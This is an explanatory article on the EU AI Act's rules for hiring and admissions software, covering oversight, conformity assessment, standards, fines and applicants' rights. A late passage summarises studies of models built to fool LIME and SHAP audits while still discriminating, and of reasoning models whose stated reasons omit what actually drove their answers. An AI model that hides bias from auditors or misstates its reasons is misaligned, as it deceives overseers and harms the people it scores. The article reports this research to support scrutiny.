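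To test its overseers, the employer could take 60 old CVs on which three experienced recruiters agree, give 20 of them a clearly wrong score and ask its staff to review all 60. If they correct six of the 20 wrong scores and reverse two of the 40 right ones, c is 30% and r is 5%. The employer can then use these values and the tool's real error rate in the formula above to check whether the review helps.

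One such test gives a very imprecise estimate of c. If a recruiter corrects six of 20 wrong scores, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. Testing ten recruiters on 20 wrong scores each would narrow this to roughly 24% to 37%, if they all work in much the same way. People may also be more alert during a test, especially when a third of the scores are wrong. Langer and colleagues add that such studies require expertise, that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat the studies after updates or changes of staff.

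They suggest combining the two, with an empirical test where the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. The provider could test the interface with recruiters from several of its customers before the sale, and each employer could then run a smaller check with its own staff and workload.

### The lack of a ground truth

Both approaches assume that someone knows which decisions were wrong. This is easy to tell when a diploma was missed, but, as Langer and colleagues note, it is much harder to tell when a decision was unfair, because definitions of fairness conflict.

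A provider might design a system that ranks job applicants to have equal error rates, while a recruiter using it moves five women up the list because she wants equal selection rates. She believes she has corrected a bias, but by the provider's standard she has added errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* whether the provider's idea of fairness binds the deployer's overseer, which the Act leaves unclear. Without a stable idea of the right outcome, it is also hard to show that automation bias led an overseer to the wrong one. For now, they consider expert testimony the only workable way to prove it.

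The employer can reduce the problem by writing down its standard of fairness before the test. This also addresses another of Langer and colleagues' concerns, that a company can in hindsight defend almost any form of oversight as the best possible.

Checking whether review helps also doesn't require knowing the right answer in every case. Review reduces the number of errors exactly when more than half of the reversals are right. In the example, the reviewer reversed 75 decisions and was right about 30 of them, or 40%. A panel that reread only those 75 files would find that her review increased the number of errors. To estimate how many errors she missed, the panel would also have to read a sample of the other files.

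Simple statistics can mislead without such a panel. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at correction rates, reasons, review times and training, but warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight. The reviewer in the example changed 7.5% of all decisions, but a colleague who changed only 3%, and was right each time, would have done far better.

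### Whether oversight shifts the blame

Critics think a human reviewer can make matters worse even if she never changes a decision. *Humanwashing* quotes Green's argument that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm. The phrase "human in the loop" reassures the public, but the human may have only one minute to review each CV. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that overseers may be responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do so.

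If the ranker places a well-qualified 58-year-old woman 312th, the software company can point out that the recruiter was free to open her CV, and the employer can say that it appointed a trained overseer. The recruiter then has to explain a decision she did not knowingly make.

Defenders of human oversight reply that having none is worse. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) identifies several arguments that link oversight to fairness, including that it can reduce bias and error and that it makes natural persons accountable. If nobody has the task of questioning the ranking, a mistake may go uncorrected and a rejected applicant may find no one who can answer for it. Teodorescu and colleagues also mention human dignity and legitimacy, and note that people trust an AI system more if they know that a person is involved. However, people may trust the system just as much if that person never changes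 anything.

The wording of the Act supports defenders of human oversight to some extent. The Act requires oversight in addition to its rules on risk, data and accuracy, and it places its duties on the provider and the deployer, not on the individual recruiter. An employer that gives a recruiter 600 CVs to review in one afternoon has arguably breached Article 26(2), so her failure to spot an error is evidence against the employer.

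The critics' objection is most serious where a provider counts human review as one of its measures when judging residual risk under Article 9. With the reviewer from the example, the provider could accurately claim that oversight removes 30% of the tool's errors, even though the total number of errors would have risen by 15%. A provider that relies on oversight should have to show both figures, measured with reviewers under realistic time pressure.

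## Proving compliance and enforcing the rules

Before selling a tool, a provider must document how it built and tested the tool, assess the tool against the Act's requirements and declare that it complies. If the tool evaluates students, applicants or workers, no outside body checks this work before the sale.

### From finished system to sale

Before the first employer can use the CV ranker, its provider has to:

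1. write the technical documentation (Article 11);
2. make sure that the ranker records events automatically (Article 12);
3. write instructions for use (Article 13);
4. set up a quality management system (Article 17);
5. carry out the conformity assessment (Article 43);
6. sign an EU declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark (Articles 47 and 48);
7. register itself and the ranker in the EU database (Article 49).

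The technical documentation explains what the ranker optimises for, why the provider designed it that way, what data it used and how it tested the result. Annex IV also requires test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The dates matter because the provider must set its metrics and thresholds before it tests. If the document that sets a threshold is dated after the test the ranker passed, an inspector has good reason to be suspicious. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the ranker goes on the market.

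Article 12 sets few requirements for what the logs must contain. They have to help people identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use, but only remote biometric identification systems have a list of minimum entries. For recruitment tools, Punzi and colleagues ask more specifically whether the logs are enough to reconstruct the chain of events behind a result, and whether the provider logs borderline cases, such as an applicant just below the cut-off. For the employer's ranker, a useful log would contain at least the vacancy, the version of the model, each applicant's score and rank, and any change the recruiter made.

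The instructions for use include the ranker's accuracy, its known risks and the oversight it needs. The provider also uploads them to the EU database, where entries for education and employment systems are public. Journalists can read them there, so a provider worried about scrutiny has a reason to keep them vague.

Article 17 lists 13 elements of a quality management system, from data management and test procedures to incident reporting and staff responsibilities. A company with ten employees may implement them on a smaller scale than a large one. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies simplify some elements if they have no partner or linked companies. Previously, only microenterprises could do so.

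### Assessment by the provider itself

For points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include education and employment, Article 43(2) prescribes an assessment by "internal control". The European Commission's *Article 43* confirms that this procedure involves no notified body, meaning an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its development process matches that documentation. It then signs the declaration on its own responsibility.

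A CE mark on a CV ranker therefore means that the seller considers the ranker compliant. An employer who knows the mark from medical devices, many of which a notified body has assessed, could easily assume that such a body has assessed the ranker too.

Providers of biometric systems may assess their own compliance only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for those standards. A provider of a CV-ranking system may assess its own compliance even if no standard exists.

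Recital 125 justifies self-assessment partly by outside assessors' limited experience with this kind of risk, at least in the early years. Outside assessment could also delay updates, because a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A provider that replaces its model twice a year might have to wait for an outside body each time. And without an agreed limit on the gap between men's and women's results, it is unclear what standard that body would apply.

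Hiring software should be checked before sale because rejected applicants rarely notice when it discriminates, and the law shouldn't depend on their complaints. The case against self-assessment is that if only the company that sells the ranker checks it, discovering a problem again depends on a complaint or a chance inspection. The provider also judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, and a strict judgement costs it money.

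The Act's rules for the most powerful AI models are the subject of a similar dispute. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

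An outside assessor would be most useful for checking facts, such as whether the provider really tested the ranker on 5,000 CVs, whether those CVs came from applicants and whether the reported error rates are right. She would be much less useful for judging whether nine lost university places a year are acceptable. This is a reason to have the test results checked independently, which is cheaper than a full assessment. The Act doesn't require such a check, but a university can ask for one in its tender.

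The Commission can also extend outside assessment to education and employment through a delegated act. Under Article 43(6), it must consider how well internal control protects fundamental rights and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments. It will struggle to judge how well internal control works unless authorities inspect enough systems to know how often providers' assessments are wrong.

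### What a harmonised standard does

Requirements such as "sufficiently representative" data and "appropriate" accuracy are hard to program. Technical standards are supposed to turn them into specific steps. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write these standards.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard gains legal effect only after the Commission confirms that it accurately reflects the Act and cites it in the Official Journal. Anyone who follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, so an authority that objects has to show that the system still breaches the Act. Providers may ignore the standards, but then they have to explain from scratch why their own solution is good enough.

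The standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional package of measures", which included a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared.

| Subject | Standard | Main articles | Status in October 2026 |
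|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | In development |
| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | 12–14 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | In development |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the published standard as part of this broader set and not specific to any sector. The standard sets out how an organisation should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. Such a standard can require a company to set a limit on the gap between men's and women's scores and to act when the ranker exceeds it, but it is hardly suited to specifying what that limit should be.

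The drafts on bias and accuracy deal with this more directly. But since the Act sets no limit, they are more likely to cover how providers should choose and report a metric than what value it should reach. They will probably not include a European version of the four-fifths rule.

EN 18286 may not create a presumption of conformity yet. iTeh's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed it as "Not Harmonized" in June 2026, before the standard was published. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, calls it a harmonised standard in force since 14 October 2026. But the presumption depends on a citation in the Official Journal, and a European standard can take effect without one. A provider should check for the citation before relying on the standard.

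Article 40(1) presumes that high-risk systems which follow a cited standard meet the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15). The only finished standard covers quality management, which is in Article 17, part of Section 3. Read literally, the Act therefore grants no presumption for following that standard, even if it is cited. The legislators probably didn't intend this. The amended Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for the obligations in both sections, though only in connection with new standards for companies that must also follow other product laws.

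### Whether standards bodies should decide questions of rights

Standards organisations have long experience with technical matters such as the strength of lift cables, but people disagree about whether they should also write rules on bias. The dispute is mainly about who takes part in writing the standards, who can read them and whether rules on bias are really technical.

National standards bodies vote on the drafts. According to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 further organisations have partner or liaison status in the AI committee, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. They could comment on the quality management draft during its public enquiry, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. This gives groups concerned about discrimination some input, but no vote. A large software company can also more easily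 pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years than an equality body can, and next year's applicants have no organisation to represent them.

The standards also cost money. DIN (2026), the German standards institute, sells the German edition of EN 18286 from €149.80. Providers can easily afford this, but it is odd to charge for a text that helps determine whether people's rights are protected. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The ruling should help people get access to a standard once the Commission has cited it, but it is less clear whether the ruling covers standards still awaiting citation.

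Defenders of standards can reply that they are voluntary, that the Commission reviews them, and that it can adopt common specifications if they fail. Without standards, each provider would pick its own method, which may be worse, because a company that sells CV-ranking software is less neutral than a committee that includes trade unions. Standards also don't bind courts in discrimination cases.

Those are good arguments for standards on how to record tests or calculate error rates, but they are weaker where the choice of method decides who benefits. In the earlier example, a tool shortlisted 38% of one group and 24% of another but had equal error rates. It would pass a standard that required providers to compare error rates and be flagged by one that required them to compare selection rates, though both requirements look technical. The safest solution is to require both figures, which leaves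 the choice between them to legislators and courts. A committee under pressure to finish quickly might well prefer a single number because it's easier to test.

### What is hard to document with a language model

Some systems would be hard to document even with a complete set of standards. Punzi and colleagues' toolkit for recruitment tools divides the requirements into 94 checklist items, and some of the hardest concern tools that send CVs to another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues identify these problems but don't measure their size, and nobody has yet tested the toolkit with users. It still cites Article 10(5), which the Omnibus replaced with Article 4a.

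A language model may score the same CV differently each time. Suppose repeated scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, and two applicants have long-run averages of 71 and 70. If the variation is random and normally distributed, the difference between their scores in a single run has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24. The applicant with the lower average then comes out ahead in 41% of runs. Averaging ten runs for each applicant reduces this to 23%.

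An accuracy figure for such a ranker means little unless the provider says how many runs were averaged to get it. The log must contain the score the recruiter saw, because that score may not be reproducible later. Punzi and colleagues also ask for the model's settings, including its temperature, which controls how random the output is, and for the threshold below which the provider considers inconsistencies negligible. The provider has to choose that threshold itself, and could reasonably base it on how often an applicant moves in or out of the top 40.

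A second problem is that the model may change after the provider has assessed the system. Punzi and colleagues give replacing the underlying model as an example of a possible substantial modification. The Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, but this exemption covers systems that continue to learn after the sale, and replacing the model with a supplier's new version isn't learning in that sense.

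The provider may have another way to avoid a new conformity assessment, because a change counts as a substantial modification only if the initial assessment did not foresee it. The provider could document in advance that it will adopt new versions of the model if they pass the same 500 paired tests within the same limits. It is uncertain whether this would count as foreseeing the change, since the provider would have planned the test but not the new model, which may not exist yet. Documenting the plan is still better than learning from customers that the supplier has changed the model.

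The provider also depends on its supplier for evidence, and most of the details have to come from their written agreement under Article 25(4). The Omnibus strengthened this part of the Act by expressly naming AI models in Article 25(4) and by making a breach of Article 25(2) or (4) punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

If an employer turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool, Article 25(2) now lists what the chatbot's provider must generally give the employer: sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Article 25(4) has no such list and requires only that the agreement between the supplier and the high-risk system's provider enable that provider to comply fully. For a CV ranker, a good agreement would include advance notice of new versions, continued access to the old version for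 some months, and the results of the supplier's own bias tests.

The AI Office may recommend model terms for these contracts, but Punzi and colleagues report that it hadn't published any when they wrote. The fine gives a small company more leverage, but it may not apply to every supplier. The new entry in Article 99 covers "providers and operators", which includes developers of general-purpose models but apparently not a firm that only sells a dataset or a labelling tool.

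### The deployer's duties during use

Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for using the system, which gives those instructions a legal force that most manuals lack. If the instructions for the admissions tool forbid rejecting applicants by score alone, a university that rejects everyone below 60 points breaches the Act. A provider can also easily abuse this rule by telling recruiters to "review every application carefully", which shifts the blame to any employer that bought the ranker to avoid reviewing every application.

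The deployer must also ensure that the input data it controls are suitable, monitor the system according to the instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The university could have to stop in March, with 8,000 files still to read. It needs a plan for continuing without the tool, because otherwise it will be tempted to overlook signs of risk.

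Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Six months is short for detecting discrimination. The employer in the earlier example would need data from around 25 vacancies to find a gap in the ranker's treatment of a minority, and collecting that data may take years. But data protection law limits how long the employer may keep 600 people's CVs. A sensible compromise is to delete the CVs early and keep the scores, ranks and model versions for longer, with codes in place of names.

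### The provider's monitoring

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, so waiting for complaints isn't enough. The ranker's provider could ask each customer every quarter for the selection rates of men and women, the number of overrides and the reasons for them. It could then see patterns across 200 employers that no single employer could find alone.

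The provider has to write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission was going to prescribe a template, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template. Both are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duty takes practical effect. A provider that waits for them will have little time to add monitoring to its contracts, and a customer that signed in 2026 may not want to share its figures.

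### Serious incidents

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to property, and any malfunction or incident that directly or indirectly leads to an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, so one discriminatory rejection might qualify.

If the employer discovers on 3 March that the ranker deducts points for maternity leave, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The provider must report to the authority as soon as it finds a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it, or where applicable the deployer, became aware of the incident. Here, that means by 18 March at the latest. The limit is two days for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in at least two other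 member states. A ranker with customers across Europe could easily meet that definition.

The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. This rule can conflict with a quick repair, so the provider should save a copy of the faulty version and tell the authority before correcting the ranker.

Maternity leave is an easy case because the discrimination is direct. When discrimination is indirect, often only a court can settle whether the rule was justified. If the ranker puts older applicants 30 places lower on average, the provider can argue that it has nothing to report because nobody has established an infringement. So the reporting duty will probably work better for crude errors than for the gradual disadvantages more typical of scoring systems.

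### Who enforces the rules

Each member state designates its own market surveillance authorities, and for ordinary education and employment systems it can largely choose which body to designate. The authority may demand the full documentation and the training, validation and testing data. It may also see the source code if it needs the code to assess the system and other checks have proved insufficient. It can order the provider to correct the system or take it off the market. Under Article 82, it can also require measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental rights, so following a harmonised standard doesn't protect the provider completely.

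The AI Office replaces the national authority in two situations: when the same company or corporate group developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model behind it, and when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Office then has authority over the provider, but over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group.

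| Example | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A small company's CV ranker, built on a rented language model | National authority | National authority |
| An AI developer's recruitment tool, built on its own language model and sold to a bank | AI Office | National authority |
| The same tool, when the developer hires its own staff with it | AI Office | AI Office |
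| A ranker built into a very large job platform and used by an outside employer | AI Office | National authority |

The division makes sense for the model, because 27 authorities would otherwise ask one developer for the same files. It is less convenient when a single hiring process discriminates, because the cause may lie in the score, the employer's cut-off or both. A national authority that suspects the provider in the second example has to ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why.

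The AI Office will also have to find time for such requests. According to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 about safety incidents with their latest models. A biased CV ranker may seem minor compared with those incidents, even if it affects 100,000 applicants.

### Fines

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* reproduces the amended rules on penalties. The ceilings for companies depend on the provision they breach:

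| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Duties of providers (Article 16) and deployers (Article 26), cooperation between suppliers and providers (Article 25), transparency (Article 50) | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. Since the Omnibus, the lower amount also applies to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, unless the fine is for a banned practice. A software group with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million for selling a ranker without proper bias tests, while an independent company with a turnover of €8 million risks up to €240,000.

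The maximum fine alone is not much of a deterrent for the smaller company. If the tests cost €100,000 and the company considered only the fine, it would save money by skipping them unless it expected at least a 42% chance of paying the maximum. An order to take its only product off the market would do far more harm, so how often authorities inspect probably matters more than the size of the maximum fine. When deciding on a fine, authorities must also consider how they learned of the breach and whether the company reported it, which rewards providers for reporting their own breaches.

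Article 99(4) lists breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million, but it omits Article 73, which requires providers to report serious incidents to the authority. The list does include Article 26, so a deployer that fails to tell the provider about a serious incident risks the fine. A provider with no reporting procedure also risks it, because it breaches Article 17, which the list covers through Article 16. A provider that has a procedure but ignores it arguably falls outside Article 99(4), and its penalty then depends on national law.

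Article 27 is missing from the list as well. A university that starts using its admissions tool without a fundamental rights impact assessment breaks the law, but the Act sets no specific fine for this. Article 99(1) still requires member states to provide effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement. These may be warnings or other non-monetary measures. Article 99(8) lets each state decide how far authorities may fine public bodies, and most of the organisations that must carry out the assessment are public.

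The AI Office has wider powers. It can fine companies under its supervision for breaching any applicable provision, up to the €15 million or 3% ceiling, and can add periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until they comply. But it supervises a deployer only if that deployer or its group also provides the system. It therefore doesn't supervise a university that buys its tool from a software company, and the penalty the university risks for skipping the assessment depends on its country.

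## What an evaluated person can demand

When an authority fines an employer, the rejected applicants receive none of the money and may never hear about the case. But they have some rights of their own under the AI Act, the GDPR and equality law. Suppose one of the 600 applicants for the employer's accounting job is a well-qualified woman who spent two years out of work, at home with a child. The CV ranker puts her 312th, the recruiter opens the top 40 files, and she gets a two-line rejection.

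### Notice that AI is involved

Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must inform those people. This covers the CV ranker even though a recruiter chooses whom to invite. Digital Policy Alert classifies the provision as a right of the person concerned, but the deployer only has to say that it uses such a system. Recital 93 suggests adding the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. The sentence "We use AI in recruitment" on a form would probably satisfy the article, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that software had ranked her.

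The article doesn't specify when the notice must arrive. Notice is far more useful before people apply, because a blind applicant can then ask for another format, and someone with a career gap can explain it in the cover letter.

Article 26(7) has a clearer deadline. An employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. If it wants software to rank staff for promotion, it must tell the works council first, though national law determines whether the council can object. The paragraph is less suited to hiring, because outside applicants aren't yet workers. National law sometimes fills this gap. In Germany, for example, an employer needs the works council's approval for its guidelines on selecting staff, even if AI drew them up.

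Neither duty applies when a private employer uses a tool that was on the market before 2 December 2027 and hasn't changed since. An applicant whose rejection doesn't mention AI can't tell whether the employer used no AI, used an exempt or older tool, or broke the law.

### What Article 86 offers

Article 86 gives the applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if her case meets four conditions:

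- The deployer has taken a decision about her.
- It did so on the basis of output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way.
- She considers that this harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on her own view, so she doesn't have to prove discrimination first. The second is more open to dispute, because the article covers decisions "on the basis of" the output, while Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. This difference doesn't matter if nobody opened the CV. If the recruiter had read it for five minutes before rejecting the applicant, the employer could argue that the decision was based mainly on that reading. A recital can't override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret vague wording.

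The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A good answer might read: "Software scored all 600 CVs. Yours received 58 points and came 312th. Our recruiter read the top 40, which all had at least 70 points, and nobody read yours. Your career gap lowered your score." The last sentence matters because, under Recital 171, the explanation should also help people exercise their rights, and the applicant can hardly challenge a deduction she doesn't know about. An employer might nevertheless leave it out and argue that the ranking itself was the main element.

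An employer often needs the provider's help to write the explanation that an applicant can claim under Article 86. Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe how the system can help explain its output, but only "where applicable". An employer should therefore check that the instructions cover this before it buys a system that ranks applicants, because the applicant's claim is against the employer.

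Article 86 sets no deadline for answering a request for an explanation. Article 99(4) doesn't list violations of Article 86 among the breaches with a fixed maximum fine, so the penalty for ignoring a request depends on national law.

The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides it. For fully automated decisions, that law is mainly the GDPR. For people who work through online platforms, it is Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which member states had to transpose by 2 December 2026. The directive covers any decision that an automated system took or supported, so a tutor whose platform suspends her account over her ratings would normally rely on it.

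### When the right to an explanation starts

Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rule that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk doesn't apply until 2 December 2027. An applicant rejected in March 2027 could still argue that she can already use Article 86, because it refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III" and the annex is part of a law in force.

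The employer has a stronger reply under Article 111(2), which exempts systems put on the market before December 2027 until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers any ranker in use in March 2027, so its deployer doesn't yet owe an explanation under Article 86.

Even after that date, an applicant to a private employer with an old, unchanged tool will have to rely on the GDPR.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

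Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71 gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human review of her case, give her own view and contest the decision. Human review may be the most valuable right for a rejected applicant, because it requires someone to read her application.

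Two rulings of the Court of Justice have made these rules considerably stronger. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), a German credit agency calculated a woman's credit score and a bank refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. But according to the German court, a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would owe no explanation and the bank wouldn't have the information to give one.

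In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this means the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Sending her a complex formula isn't enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

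### A ranking that a person approves

In *SCHUFA*, the bank formally made the decision, much as the recruiter does in the example. The ruling best fits a job portal that scores people on its own account and sells the scores to employers. If employers nearly always follow the scores, the portal itself makes automated decisions. The provider of an ordinary CV ranker usually processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf, so the employer remains responsible.

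The table shows how the two laws probably apply to different kinds of human involvement, assuming that the AI Act covers the ranker.

| What happened to the application | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| The software ranked it 312th and nobody opened it | Very probably applies | Adds only what the GDPR doesn't provide |
| The recruiter confirmed all 560 rejections with one click | Very probably applies, because the click changed nothing | Adds only what the GDPR doesn't provide |
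| The recruiter read it but almost always follows the score | Arguable since *SCHUFA* | Applies |
| The recruiter read it and rejected it for reasons of her own | Doesn't apply | Doubtful, unless the score also played a part |

The Court hasn't said how often a person must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it. An employer that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs records showing that its recruiters change results. A low number of overrides doesn't prove that recruiters draw strongly on the score, since the score may be right most of the time.

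The employer could also concede that Article 22 applies but argue that the ranker is necessary for entering into a contract. The EU's data protection authorities have accepted that this may be true for a company that receives tens of thousands of applications. The argument is hard to defend for 600 applications, which the recruiter could read in about 50 hours.

### Proposals to change these rules

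In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act. EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council's first draft appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a later draft, confirms that the April text kept the prohibition. But that text changed a recital on the contract exception, so an employer would no longer have to show that *only* a fully automated process could have taken the decision. This would weaken the argument that the recruiter could have read the 600 CVs herself, so rejected applicants could lose some protection even if Article 22 keeps its structure.

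The member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. Negotiations can't start before then (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). According to MLex, a joint draft from two of the Parliament's committees largely keeps an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions (*Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). For now, Article 22 applies unchanged.

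The reform could also affect the right of access, which lets the applicant ask for a copy of her data, including her score and rank, whether or not a person was involved in the decision. Liberties' *Tech & Rights* warns that the proposed changes to Article 12 would make such requests harder. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, and an employer might use this ground to refuse an applicant who is preparing a discrimination claim. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the reform would weaken workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers.

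### Whether a sound explanation is possible

If a ranker adds up ten fixed weights, the employer can explain a score exactly. Most rankers are more complicated, and the available explanation methods can give different reasons for the same CV's score.

Suppose the ranker deducts 16 points for a career gap unless an applicant has a recent professional certificate. The applicant has a gap and no certificate, so she gets 58 points instead of 74. The lowest score in the top 40 is 70, so the deduction keeps her out of the top 40.

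| Method | Possible answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | "Career gap: −8 points. No recent certificate: −8 points." | Changing either one would have restored all 16 points |
| Counterfactual | "With a recent certificate, you would have scored 74." | Without the gap, she would also have scored 74 |
| Language model's stated reason | "Limited experience with current accounting software." | Whether this had any effect on the score |

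Feature attribution divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the features of her CV. One common method, Shapley values, changes the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the effects. Take as the reference an applicant with a certificate and no gap, who scores 74. Adding the gap first costs nothing, because the certificate protects her, whereas adding it after removing the certificate costs 16 points. The gap's share is therefore:

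½ × (74 − 74) + ½ × (58 − 74) = −8

The certificate gets the same share. The arithmetic is correct, but the applicant will probably conclude that a certificate would have raised her score to 66, which is still too low. The result also depends on whom she is compared with. If she is compared with someone who has neither a gap nor a certificate, the gap accounts for all 16 points. An employer worried about a discrimination claim would prefer the first comparison.

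Attribution methods can also miss what a model does. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built deliberately discriminatory models whose explanations looked harmless. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial variations of a case, many of which don't resemble real people. The models detected these variations and applied a non-discriminatory rule to them, while still discriminating in real cases. Few providers would build such a model, but the experiment shows that an attribution with no sign of discrimination doesn't prove that a ranker is fair.

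A counterfactual is easier to verify, because anyone with access to the ranker can change the CV and score it again. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* also gives this kind of explanation some legal support. But several counterfactuals are usually true, and the employer chooses which to report. The one about the certificate makes the rejection look avoidable by the applicant, while the one about the career gap points to possible sex discrimination. She should therefore ask specifically what her score would have been without the gap.

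If the ranker uses a language model, the model can write its own reasons. These often sound more convincing than a list of points, but they are the least reliable of the three. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hints changed the models' answers. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

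Karvonen and Marks (2025) found the same problem in hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they gave models CVs and realistic details about the employer, and found differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race and sex. The models could infer an applicant's group from clues such as their college, and the models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. Newer models' reasoning may reflect their decisions more accurately, but an employer can't assume so. It can test the stated reason by adding experience with the accounting software to the CV and averaging the scores from several runs. If the average stays at 58, the stated reason was wrong.

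The employer can therefore give a limited but technically sound explanation, even if nobody fully understands the model, by saying which changes to this CV would have altered the score and by how much. The employer shouldn't pass on reasons the model generates without testing them.

### Complaining to an authority

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has breached the AI Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be personally affected, so a trade union or a journalist can complain too. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work and handle it under its own procedures. The article doesn't entitle a job applicant who complains to a decision, let alone to a new assessment of her CV.

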